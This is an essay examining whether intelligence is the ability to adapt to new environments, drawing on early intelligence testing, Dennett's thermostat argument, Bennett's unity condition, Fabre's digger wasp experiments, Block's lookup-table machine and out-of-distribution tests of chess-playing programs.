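# Is intelligence the ability to adapt to new environments? From Dennett's thermostat to machine learning benchmarks

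## What it means to say that intelligence is adaptation

Intelligence is often defined as the ability to adapt to new environments. Psychologists proposed versions of this definition while they were building the first intelligence tests, and researchers who study animal minds and artificial intelligence (AI) still use it. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, the philosopher of science Marta Halina found it to be a common theme in the cognitive-science literature. Anyone who accepts the definition can judge the intelligence of an animal or a machine by changing its surroundings and seeing whether it copes.

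Stockfish, the strongest chess program in 2025, cannot handle a variant called Horde. White starts Horde with 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything White has, but Stockfish looks for checkmate. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) had to use another program, Fairy-Stockfish, as the opponent for the Horde games in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, because its programmers had built in support for chess variants. People play Horde without any extra programming, and Black wins 52 percent of their games on Lichess, an online chess server.

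People can even work out a changed rule for themselves. *The Othello AI Arena* (2025) describes a graduate student, a good chess player, who tried altered versions of the disc-flipping game Othello. In one version, pieces could jump over obstacles to capture; in another, the player with fewer pieces could take several turns in a row. The student reported using the first game to try out moves and learn how things worked, and trying to win only later. This is one person's account of their own play, but *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) makes the same observation about Go. Skilled players move to boards of other sizes and shapes, including a map of the English city of Milton Keynes, without relearning the game. The paper suggests they can do this because they understand Go explicitly as a game, with an adversary, a goal and rules.

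Stockfish may already have much of the ability that the student shows. Fairy-Stockfish grew out of Stockfish and uses the same kind of search through possible moves, so much of what Horde requires was already there. Stockfish lacked a statement of the new objective in a form its search could use. A system can therefore fail in a new setting because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability but does not receive the situation in a form it can use. Many tests of adaptability cannot distinguish between these two causes.

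### Definition, requirement or hallmark

"Intelligence is adaptability" can express three claims, and different evidence would refute each of them.

If "intelligence is adaptation" is a definition, then everything intelligent adapts and everything that adapts is intelligent. The philosopher Ellen Fridland's account, as Halina describes it, comes close to this. It has a success condition (the agent achieves its goal) and a flexibility condition (it does so by changing its behaviour, representations or processing when the situation changes). Halina presents the two together as necessary and sufficient for intelligence, but adds in a footnote that Fridland strictly argued this for learning, which in turn serves as a criterion of intelligence.

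The definition would be wrong if something could adapt without being intelligent, or be intelligent without adapting. The immune system seems to do the first. It learns to recognise viruses it has never encountered and remembers them for years, yet few people would call it intelligent. A defender can reply that an immune system has no goals of its own and so fails the success condition. That may be right, but the definition then depends heavily on the meaning of "goal", and someone has to say which things have goals.

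Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that a scientific definition replaces a vague everyday word and should be judged by its similarity to the old usage, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. The zoologist's definition of "fish", for example, excludes whales, which the everyday word once covered, but nobody thinks this refutes it. On this view, the immune system counts against defining intelligence as adaptation, but the definition's merits might outweigh that. Chen compares environmental adaptation with five rivals (IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward, learning efficiency and prediction) and favours a version of prediction. Halina is more sceptical of trying to define intelligence at all, and concludes that "intelligence" is an umbrella term too general for detailed scientific work.

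The immune system is not a counterexample to the claim that adaptability is only necessary for intelligence. A counterexample would have to be an intelligent thing that cannot adapt. The usual candidate is AlphaGo, the program that outplayed the best human Go players. Halina grants that it can be creative within standard Go and that it can do nothing outside it. Whether AlphaGo refutes the claim depends on whether great skill in a single domain counts as intelligence. Like many writers, Halina reserves the word for ability across many domains. That is a reasonable choice, but it comes close to making the claim true by definition, in which case no machine could count against it.

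The weakest claim is that adaptability is a hallmark of intelligence, meaning good evidence of it. Halina's example is a raven that reaches food on a hanging string by pulling up a length, stepping on it and pulling again. If the raven has never met food on a string before, its success looks like a hallmark of intelligent behaviour. A single exception does not refute such a claim, but finding that unintelligent systems pass the test about as often as intelligent ones would.

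Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten intelligent systems pass a certain test, and one in ten other systems do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is intelligent by nine, and a failure divides them by nine. Now suppose that the test comes in a format that many intelligent systems cannot read, so that only half of the intelligent systems pass, while the pass rate for other systems stays the same. A pass is still decent evidence of intelligence, because it multiplies the odds by five, but a failure is now poor evidence against it, because it cuts the odds by less than half.

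The strength of a hallmark also depends on what is being tested. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, Chollet (2019) explains that playing chess well is evidence of general ability in a person but little evidence of it in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used some general ability to learn it, whereas a program may owe its skill entirely to the intelligence of its programmers. An older case shows how inferring intelligence from chess can go wrong. In 1821 the engineer Robert Willis argued that the Turk, a chess-playing automaton that had toured Europe, must be under human control because no mechanism could vary its operations to meet the changing circumstances of a game. As Halina recounts, a person was indeed hidden in the cabinet, but chess programs have since shown that Willis's claim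 about mechanisms was false.

### The psychologists' definitions

Adaptation entered intelligence testing as one of several names for judgment. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon wanted a quick way to find out which Paris schoolchildren were intellectually behind others of their age. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, placed judgment at the centre of intelligence and also called it good sense, practical sense, initiative and "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". He chose judgment because a person's other faculties can be much weaker or stronger than their intelligence. Helen Keller was blind and deaf but very intelligent. A girl Binet was then observing had a far better memory than her examiners, who still put her in one of the lowest clinical classes of the day.

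The German psychologist William Stern defined intelligence, in the wording that American psychologists quoted, as "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". His book *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence*, finished in 1912, calls intelligence a "formal" efficiency and talent a "material" one. Roughly, talent is tied to a particular subject, such as music, and intelligence is not.

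In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* ran a symposium on what intelligence is and how to measure it, and Stern's formula got a mixed reception. Colvin, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, found it too narrow because its emphasis on problems excludes animals that learn only by trial and error. Colvin also thought that defining intelligence as adaptability to the environment was too broad, because that would include the instincts of ants, bees and wasps, and preferred to define it as the capacity to learn. Rudolf Pintner stayed closest to Stern, defining intelligence as the ability to adapt adequately "to relatively new situations in life". For Pintner this meant breaking old habits and forming new ones easily, and ultimately having a modifiable nervous system.

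Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921), instead defined intellect as the power of good responses, judged by truth or fact. Under this definition, a correct answer to a familiar question counts, so novelty isn't required. In the same work, Lewis Terman endorsed the psychologist Ernst Meumann's objection that Stern's definition gives no clue for judging the value of different kinds of adaptation. Terman thought psychologists should first find out what life demands of intelligence and then analyse the mental functions that meet those demands. He also warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a given set of tests.

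Meumann's objection is serious, and the breadth of the word "adaptation" strengthens it. Stockton (1921), in *The Definition of Intelligence in Relation to Modern Methods of Mental Measurement*, sorted adaptations into types ranging from those in the inorganic world, through tropisms, reflexes and instincts, to intentional adaptation. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, in *The Psychology of Intelligence*, went further and described every response, whether an outward act or a thought, as a re-adaptation that restores a disturbed balance between organism and environment. If every response is an adaptation, then adaptation alone cannot distinguish intelligent responses from the rest, and a definition of intelligence has to add something about novelty, learning or the quality of the result. Psychologists never agreed on what to add, and Chollet notes that when two dozen prominent ones were asked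 to define intelligence in 1986, their answers still diverged.

Colvin also pointed out that most intelligence tests measure what a person has already learned, and testers infer the ability to learn from that. The inference holds only if everyone who takes the test has had the same opportunity to learn the material, a condition that applies to machines as much as to children. A child who has never seen a sentence-completion exercise may score differently from one who has done hundreds, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

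### Terms for describing the tests

An environment can be new to a system alone or to its developers as well. The chess variant Horde is new to Stockfish, but the programmers of Fairy-Stockfish already knew it, so that program's success at Horde reflects their foresight. Chollet calls success in situations new to the system "system-centric generalization", and success in situations also new to its developers "developer-aware generalization". A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game shows neither, because no position is new to it.

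*Transfer* is good performance on a task or in a setting other than the one a system was built or trained for. *Adaptation* is a change in the system, made in response to a new environment, that lets it work well there. Either can occur without the other. Mészáros and colleagues trained a neural network on roughly half a billion chess positions, after removing about 2.5 million of unusual kinds, such as those where one side has three queens. When they tested the network on the kinds they had removed, it chose a legal move about 97 percent of the time, although the software did not force it to. The network had not changed in response to these positions, so this was transfer without adaptation. The rules of movement transferred much better than good play did. On extreme boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90 percent of the moves were still legal, but only 2 percent matched the first choice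 of the chess engine Stockfish.

The network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A *frozen model* has weights that stay fixed during a test, or while engineers train other parts around it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of some or all of the weights on a particular task, for example on ten thousand games of Horde. A *zero-shot test* uses a task the system was not trained on. The prompt may still contain a few worked examples, though some researchers would then call the test "few-shot". For example, a language model might see three words in an invented cipher with their solutions and have to decode a fourth. If engineers first fine-tune the model on that cipher, the task is no longer new to it.

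*Abstraction* means grasping a rule or relation that holds regardless of the particular objects, symbols or format. Someone who sees that red-blue-red and "ga-ti-ga" follow the same pattern has abstracted that pattern from the colours and syllables.

*Representational alignment* means, here, the fit between the form in which a task arrives and the form that a system's existing abilities can use. Most adults can multiply 48 by 27 on paper. Give them XLVIII and XXVII, forbid them to convert, and most will get stuck, though they understand multiplication as well as before. The chess network takes each position as a line of text in a standard notation. It could do nothing with a photograph of the same board, and its failure would reveal nothing about its chess. (In neuroscience and machine learning the phrase often refers to something else, the similarity between the internal codes of brains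 and neural networks.)

Binet already took precautions of this kind. The first item on the 1905 scale checks whether a child's head and eyes follow a lighted match. If the examiner suspects that the child is blind, he is told to ring a small bell behind the child's head instead and see whether the child turns towards the sound. Binet made this substitution so that a sensory defect would not be mistaken for a defect of intelligence.

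### Where the change takes place

Adaptation can happen in a system's lasting structure, in its temporary state, or at its interface with the world. Fine-tuning a neural network changes its weights, which are its lasting structure. The human counterpart is breaking old habits and forming new ones, as Pintner described.

Passing state is whatever a system holds in memory temporarily. The Othello player's guesses about the rules during that first game probably belong here. So does a language model's context, which is the text it is currently processing. A frozen model, whose weights no longer change, can follow a new rule given in its context, but it keeps no trace of the rule after the conversation ends. Someone who checked only the weights would conclude that the model had not adapted.

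A change at the interface alters how the system receives input or how its actions take effect in the world. For example, a program that turns photographs of chessboards into lines of text would let the chess network handle photographs without changing how well it plays. A single change can also alter both the interface and the system's lasting structure. Retraining a language model's *embedding layer*, the first layer, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, does this because the layer consists of weights like any other.

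It also matters who makes the change. The Othello player adjusted without outside help, whereas programmers made the changes that let Fairy-Stockfish play Horde. Both count as adaptation in the broad sense, but only the Othello case is direct evidence about the player's own abilities.

Knowing which repair works helps to explain a failure. If a converter fixes the network's trouble with photographs, the trouble was in the input. The boards with fifteen knights already arrive in the notation the network trained on, so a converter would help little, and the network more likely never learned to play such positions well.

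## Dennett's thermostat

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) compared a thermostat with a human being to explain what it takes to have beliefs. The comparison is also relevant to adaptation. A thermostat can control many kinds of machinery because almost nothing inside it is specific to heating. A system with rich senses and many ways to act fits only one kind of environment at a time, so it has to change internally when its environment changes. The essay was reprinted in the 1997 anthology *Mind Design II*, and AI researchers have since quoted its thermostat passage in an argument about how to test language models.

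### Three ways of predicting behaviour

The most basic way to predict what a thing will do is to work it out from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the physical stance. A cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance is to ignore the physics and assume that a thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The assumption fails if the clock is broken or filled with liquid helium, and then the prediction has to come from physics.

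To take the *intentional stance* is to treat something as a rational agent in order to predict its behaviour. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its position and purpose, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. As a first rule, Dennett assumes that an agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A guest at a party knows where the food is, but probably not the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, because nobody there has any use for it.

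Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes an earlier work in which Dennett took all three stances towards a chess computer. Tracing the energy through its circuits would in principle predict its moves, but nobody could finish the calculation. Someone who knew the program could work out its designed response to any move. An opponent who knows neither the circuits nor the program can still ask what a good move would be and expect the computer to make it. This often doesn't single out one move, but usually only about half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so the opponent can ignore the rest.

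Dennett calls anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system, and claims that being an intentional system is all there is to being a believer. The strategy works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. It also works, at least a little, on clams, thermostats and lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, which is a useful way to think about protecting a water pump.

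### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett's theory seems to count everything as a believer. He raises this objection himself, using the lectern in his lecture room. We could say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. So if successful prediction is enough to make something a believer, the lectern is a believer.

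Dennett replies that attributing beliefs to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Everyone already knew it would do nothing, and the objector made up a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance often gives predictions that nobody could get in practice by other means.

A harder objection is that this reply seems to make belief depend on the predictor's ignorance. An engineer who understands the thermostat doesn't need to attribute beliefs to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could likewise predict every detail of what people do from physics alone. It would be odd if we had beliefs from our own point of view but not from theirs.

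Dennett thinks the Martians would miss a real pattern in human behaviour, however good their physics is. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still not see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works on a given system is an objective matter.

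Stich calls Dennett a self-professed instrumentalist, meaning someone who regards beliefs as convenient fictions for predicting behaviour. In the work that Stich discusses, Dennett describes a woman, Mary, and two robots that act as she does. Ruth has internal processes closely modelled on Mary's, while Sally produces the same outputs by a different computation. We can predict the actions of all three equally well by attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to them. The intentional stance therefore seems to leave open what is inside a believer, which gave Dennett reason to use the thermostat to argue that not just any internal workings will do.

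### Stripping the thermostat down and building it up

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had already argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), partly as a provocation, that thermostats have beliefs. He ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy conceded that anyone can understand so simple a device without ascribing beliefs to it, but he thought its simplicity made it clearer what the ascription involves. He also saw no need to credit the thermostat with the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language for describing it.

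Dennett, who cites McCarthy's paper, is slightly more generous at first, granting the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including that the boiler is on and that turning on the boiler is the way to make the room warmer. He then takes most of this back because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so its beliefs should lose their content. It can believe that the A is too F, or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K, where the letters are blanks.

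The working rule of McCarthy's thermostat shows why blanks are enough. Let *r* be the reading from the sensor and *s* the setting:

- if *r* < *s* − 1, turn the output on;
- if *r* > *s* + 1, turn the output off;
- otherwise, leave it as it is.

With a thermometer and a boiler attached, this rule keeps a room near the chosen temperature. If an engineer replaces the thermometer with a depth gauge and the boiler with a pump, it keeps the water in a tank near a chosen level. With a speedometer and a motor, it becomes a crude speed control for a train. Tanks and trains are Dennett's own examples. Only the rule's units and setting change across the three uses.

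The rule still has one requirement, that turning the output on raises the reading. If the engineer connects a refrigerator's compressor in place of the boiler without reversing the switch, the compressor will start when the reading falls a degree below the setting and will never stop, because it only makes things colder. Dennett accordingly says that the thermostat has a "minimally demanding" representation of the world, rather than none. One of its states is about a particular boiler only because somebody connected it to that boiler.

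Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering occupants, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. He also gives it some geography, so that it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It now chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each belief-like state now follows from more kinds of evidence and leads to more conclusions and actions. The additions require a lot of machinery, since a general-purpose eye needs far more than a detector of shivering objects.

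An engineer could not easily move this device to a water tank. The state that used to mean only "the A is too F" now results from shivering people, complaints and a Canadian winter, and it leads the device to buy fuel. Little except a cold room fits all of these causes and effects. Dennett also makes the point in terms of formal logic, where a model assigns things to symbols so that a set of statements is true. Each new connection between the device and the world reduces the number of models that fit.

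McCarthy makes a similar point about codebreaking, and Dennett endorses the analogy. Three different letters in a simple substitution cipher could stand for "cat" or "dog", but a full page will almost always have only one sensible reading. The plain thermostat is like the three-letter message in that unrelated interpretations can fit it equally well.

Even for a human being, the number of possible readings never quite falls to one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost identical to ours, except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. If someone instantly exchanged you for your double there, you would never notice, just as a simple controller cannot detect whether it is regulating heat, speed or water. But the two places have to match much more closely for you than for the controller. A living room and a water tank are similar enough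 for the controller, once someone has attached it, while Twin Earth must be a virtual replica of Earth or, as Dennett puts it, "you will change state dramatically on arrival".

### Portability and adaptation

Dennett describes the result as a "two-way constraint of growing specificity" between a device and its environment. A rich device held in any one state needs a very specific environment to work. If its state is free to change, its sensors will detect a change in environment and drive it into a new state in which it works effectively.

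A device can therefore do well in a new setting for two different reasons. The thermostat does well because it represents almost nothing about its old setting, so almost nothing in it is wrong for the new one. The rich device does well by adapting. If it cannot change, it will do worse than the thermostat, because so much of what it represents is specific to its old setting. A test that moves a device without letting it change will favour devices that represent very little.

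The two moves that Dennett compares are not quite alike, though. An engineer fits the thermostat with a new sensor and a new output for the water tank, whereas the rich device arrives with the senses it already had. An unaltered thermostat lowered into the tank would go on responding to temperature and do nothing about the water level. Its portability depends on a person to provide what the previous section called representational alignment, by turning the water's depth into a reading that the rule can use. The engineer saw what heating a room and filling a tank have in common, and the thermostat contributes a rule that works the same way for both.

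It is also unclear how much Dennett counts as a "state". Suppose the rich thermostat has concluded that it is in Winnipeg in December, and its owner takes it to Singapore. It will keep ordering fuel in the tropical heat unless it can revise that conclusion, and revising it requires no change to its wiring. The thermostat then adapts entirely through a change in its temporary state, and a language model with frozen weights can make that kind of change too. So Dennett's argument doesn't by itself show that a system has to change its weights to adapt.

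Dennett also assumes that a system with good enough senses will respond appropriately to a change, but it may not. A burglar alarm with fifty sensors can still only ring. Dennett's device can do many things as well as sense many things, which helps, but it still needs some way to choose the right action for what it senses.

McCarthy gives an example from his own house, where the upstairs once got too hot because a stuck valve kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold, but neither was mistaken. The people in the house adapted by turning everything off until the whole building had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The heating system was physically capable of doing the same, but it had no information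 that its action had failed and no way to work out the remedy. McCarthy writes that a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, and would report failures and adapt to them.

### From belief to intelligence

In the thermostat passage, Dennett discusses belief, asking when a state inside a device is really about heat, or about a particular room. He doesn't define intelligence there. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) connect the passage to intelligence in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, where they quote it at length to argue that zero-shot tests are a poor measure of how human-like a language model is. They take Dennett to hold that intelligent systems don't transfer well unless they are allowed to adapt, and that this is a defining property separating human-like intelligence from simpler systems. They then call adapting well to new environments "a hallmark of intelligence".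 In a footnote, they acknowledge that Dennett's essay is about intentional systems, not reasoning.

Dennett's text gives more support to the claim that adaptation is a hallmark of intelligence than to the claim that it defines intelligence. On his account, beliefs with specific content require rich connections to the world, and a richly connected system will change when its surroundings do. If intelligent beings have beliefs of this kind, we should expect them to adapt. To infer intelligence from adaptation, we would also need to know that systems without such beliefs seldom adapt. Dennett doesn't argue for this, and the immune system, which adapts without beliefs, again counts against it.

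The passage also shows that a mechanism can be very abstract without being very intelligent. A rule that works whatever A, F and K stand for is extremely abstract, yet the device that runs on it is the simplest in Dennett's series. Yun and colleagues point out that this abstractness is useful in a component, since manufacturers can reuse one control mechanism for many purposes, and that a human-like thermostat might be very undesirable. But if a mechanism works in a new environment without changing, its success there would be poor evidence that it has a mind.

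Forty years after *True Believers*, Dennett did say what he took intelligence to be. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a Santa Fe Institute workshop held that March, summarises a talk in which he described it as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". A person who lacks the answer to a problem can still have sensible ways of proceeding. Dennett connected this capacity with choosing among heuristics, rules of thumb that often work and sometimes fail.

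A simple thermostat is never at a loss in this way, because its rule gives a response to every possible reading, but the enriched one could be. Its knowledge of geography might suggest that the room is cold while its eye shows people sitting comfortably in shirtsleeves, and it would have to decide which evidence to trust, or whether to get more. Under the later description, a rewired thermostat's success with a water tank is no sign of intelligence. The 2021 remark supports treating adaptation as a mark of intelligence better than the 1981 passage does, but it is about problems for which a system has no ready answer, and many new environments pose no such problem. Dennett also distinguished competence from comprehension, roughly doing something well from understanding what one is doing, and the thermostat has only competence with the tank.

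### What kind of richness matters

Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objects that Dennett should never have counted the thermostat as having beliefs. Bennett, who places himself in Dennett's camp, grants that a chemical explanation of behaviour goes deeper than one based on beliefs and desires and is in principle more precise. But he argues that talk of beliefs can group episodes that chemistry would leave separate. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. No single physiological description covers all of these episodes and nothing else, but "it was trying to get food" does cover them. Bennett thinks that something has beliefs only if explaining its behaviour by beliefs unites episodes in this way, a requirement he calls the unity condition.

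One of his examples fails the condition. Whenever a certain sea creature detects a trace of chemical C in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. This gets it food, but its response to the chemical fully explains the behaviour, so attributing a belief about food to it would add nothing to the explanation. Thermostats fail in the same way. Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a single mechanism explains all the behaviour that anyone might want to explain by a thermostat's goals. He thinks we can learn something from treating a thermostat as a believer, but that it is still a mistake to do so.

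Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that the condition doesn't mark a boundary. A concept that looks unifying to one theorist may look to another like inflated shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms", a list of separate automatic reactions like a plant's bending towards light. Dennett sees only differences of degree in how flexibly systems respond to reasons. No system, human or otherwise, always tracks what is appropriate in a fully principled way, just as no engineer can build a frictionless bearing.

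Dennett and Bennett disagree less than they seem to. Bennett accepts that his condition is a matter of degree, though he adds that some things don't meet it at all. They are then arguing over whether the thermostat barely meets the condition or just misses it, which makes little difference to the question of adaptation. Bennett's condition is more useful as a correction to the idea that rich connections to the world are enough for belief. A control panel with a hundred sensors, each wired to its own lamp, has many such connections, but each has a separate explanation, and saying that the panel wants something adds nothing. Dennett's enriched thermostat is different because its many inputs and actions all concern the warmth of one room. Dennett designed it that way, with states that serve as evidence for one another, but his summary mentions only systems becoming "perceptually richer and behaviorally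 more versatile", and the control panel shows that having more sensors is not enough.

Bennett also suggests how to interpret a failure. If an animal that catches flies sometimes snaps up a piece of bark blowing past, it may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may be after anything small and dark, in which case it has made no mistake. To decide between these, Bennett would look at how the animal deals with flies and bark elsewhere. If it has other ways of catching flies and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is probably after flies and mistook the bark for one. Similarly, when a machine fails on a problem in a new format, its results on the same problem in other formats are evidence about whether it lacks the ability or misread the input.

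### Rich but rigid

Bennett and Dennett agree about what could justify a prediction in new circumstances. Bennett imagines observers who have seen an animal run, swim, climb and kill to get food. Now the signs of food are of a different kind, and the animal would have to dig to reach it. The observers might expect it to dig because evolution has given it many ways of getting food, which may well include digging. Or they might expect it to dig because it learns, and has probably found out from experience that digging works here. Either way, the situation may be new only to the observers. An animal that learned to dig last year is not adapting when it digs today. Nor is an animal born with the habit, which digs because its ancestors did, much as Fairy-Stockfish plays Horde well because its programmers knew the game.

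The explanation from evolution allows for an animal whose behaviour is rich but rigid. Bennett describes a creature with a "perfectly rigid set" of links between stimuli and movements, which happen to get it food in the kind of world where it evolved. He bets that no such animal exists, but sees no contradiction in the idea. Its behaviour could satisfy the unity condition, because only the notion of getting food would tie its many habits together. It should also count as a believer by Dennett's 1981 standard, since someone who assumed it wanted food would reliably predict its behaviour while it stayed in that world.

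Such an animal would cope with many changes. If its links covered both rivers and woodland, it could move from one to the other and switch from swimming to digging without learning anything. Its temporary state would change, but its lasting structure would stay the same. A tester who moved it only between those two places would think it very adaptable. But on an island where all the food came inside hard shells, it would starve if it had no link from shells to cracking them. Elsewhere, Dennett used a digger wasp to show how rigid behaviour that looks purposeful can be.

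So rich connections to the world don't guarantee an ability to learn. But Dennett gives a practical reason why very rich systems are unlikely to work from a fixed list of reactions. Adding ten percent more inputs to a design, he notes, tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude, which engineers call combinatorial explosion. With 100 sensors that are each either on or off, a device that stored a separate response to every combination would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Ten more sensors would multiply that number by 1,024. Brains are finite and fast, and people go on learning new words and behaviours almost without limit, so Dennett infers that the brain must have some compact way of representing the world that it can extend indefinitely. The only known model of such a scheme is human language. He thinks this is a good reason to look for something like a language in the brain, but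 doesn't prove that one is there.

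## The digger wasp and the lookup-table machine

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her young to eat. She drags a cricket to the entrance, leaves it there, goes inside for a moment, comes out and pulls the cricket in. In an experiment he described in 1879, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre waited until a wasp was underground and moved her cricket a few inches away. She came out, brought the cricket back to the entrance and went in again without it. Fabre moved her cricket forty times, and she never pulled it straight in.

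*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how this experiment became a standard anecdote in cognitive science. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it in a popular book about the brain, without naming Fabre, and compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines in a computer's memory. Dennett quoted Wooldridge's version from 1973 onwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent. Halina recounts that he placed the wasp one level above a stuck record. Dennett noted that human actions have causes too, and suggested that the wasp's actions seem mechanical to us because they are "so simply caused".

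The wasp seems to go inside to check the burrow, and anyone who took the intentional stance towards her would expect her to know that she had just checked it. Moving the cricket changes nothing inside the burrow, so a wasp that understood the point of checking would soon stop. But she keeps going back in, which suggests that a cricket at the entrance triggers the next step of a fixed program. People often reason about machines in the same way. If a machine fails when they slightly change a familiar problem, they conclude that it was only following a routine.

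### Wasps that broke the loop

Many wasps do pull the cricket in, and Fabre knew this. At a second colony some distance away, he found wasps that dragged the cricket straight inside after two or three trials. The next day, in a third place, he fooled the wasp every time. He decided that the quick learners were a minority, although Keijzer can find no stated reason for this except that it fit Fabre's general view of instinct.

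Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the trick on a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On one day the wasp pulled her prey straight in after they had moved it away five times, and on the next day after four. On the last day she went back in alone seven times before pulling it in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although *The Science of Life* (1931), the book in which he probably found the story, gives it in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty repetitions.

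Later biologists got mixed results. Gerard Baerends could make a related caterpillar-hunting species repeat the visit up to twenty times, while Walter Teschner got no more than three or four repetitions from another. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen different spots around the entrance. Twelve wasps went back inside all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating the visit, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. In *More Hunting Wasps*, Fabre also describes another kind of wasp, *Tachytes*, that went back in alone however often he moved its locust.

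Even this persistence may be useful. Some of Teschner's wasps used the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they came out head first and could grab the prey. To skip the visit, they would have had to learn to turn round somewhere else. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position and going in again was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck.

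The anecdote is therefore weak evidence that *Sphex* wasps run a fixed program. But a wasp that breaks the loop need not understand what she is doing. Suppose a wasp had a built-in rule to go inside after putting down her prey, unless she had already done so five times in the last few minutes. She would pass Fabre's test on the sixth trial without any idea of what the visit was for. An observer who only counted repetitions couldn't distinguish her from a wasp that had worked out what was going on.

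Other observations show abilities that Fabre's test would not have revealed. The species Baerends studied looks after several nests at once, and sometimes visits a nest without bringing food. By changing the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests, he found that the wasp checks the food supply on these visits and adjusts how much she brings later, even on the following day. One of Teschner's wasps had a burrow on a steep sandy slope, where her caterpillar slid away each time she let go of it to turn round. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned.

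A breakdown can also have a much narrower cause than a general lack of flexibility. Halina describes a desert ant that wanders hundreds of metres looking for food and then runs straight home. If someone moves the ant just before it sets off for home, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have been right from the old spot, then starts searching for its nest where it stops. This is a standard example of brittle behaviour, as Halina says, but the ant apparently has no way to register that it was moved. Its mistake is better evidence about what information it uses than about how well it can navigate.

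### Block's machine

A wasp can thus fail a test of flexibility for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, and the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass one without any intelligence. He was criticizing the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

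Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), first strengthens the test, because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines, worked largely by spotting key words such as "father", yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This is close to defining intelligence as the ability to cope with every new situation a conversation can produce.

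He then describes a machine that meets the definition. English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so fast, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for the whole hour. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the list would even have to include pauses, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347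 and 702.

Block's argument has four steps:

1. If the capacity for sensible replies is enough for intelligence, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity.
3. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks up what other people thought of.
4. So the capacity is not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

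Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as using a lookup table, rule out intelligence. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently from ours.

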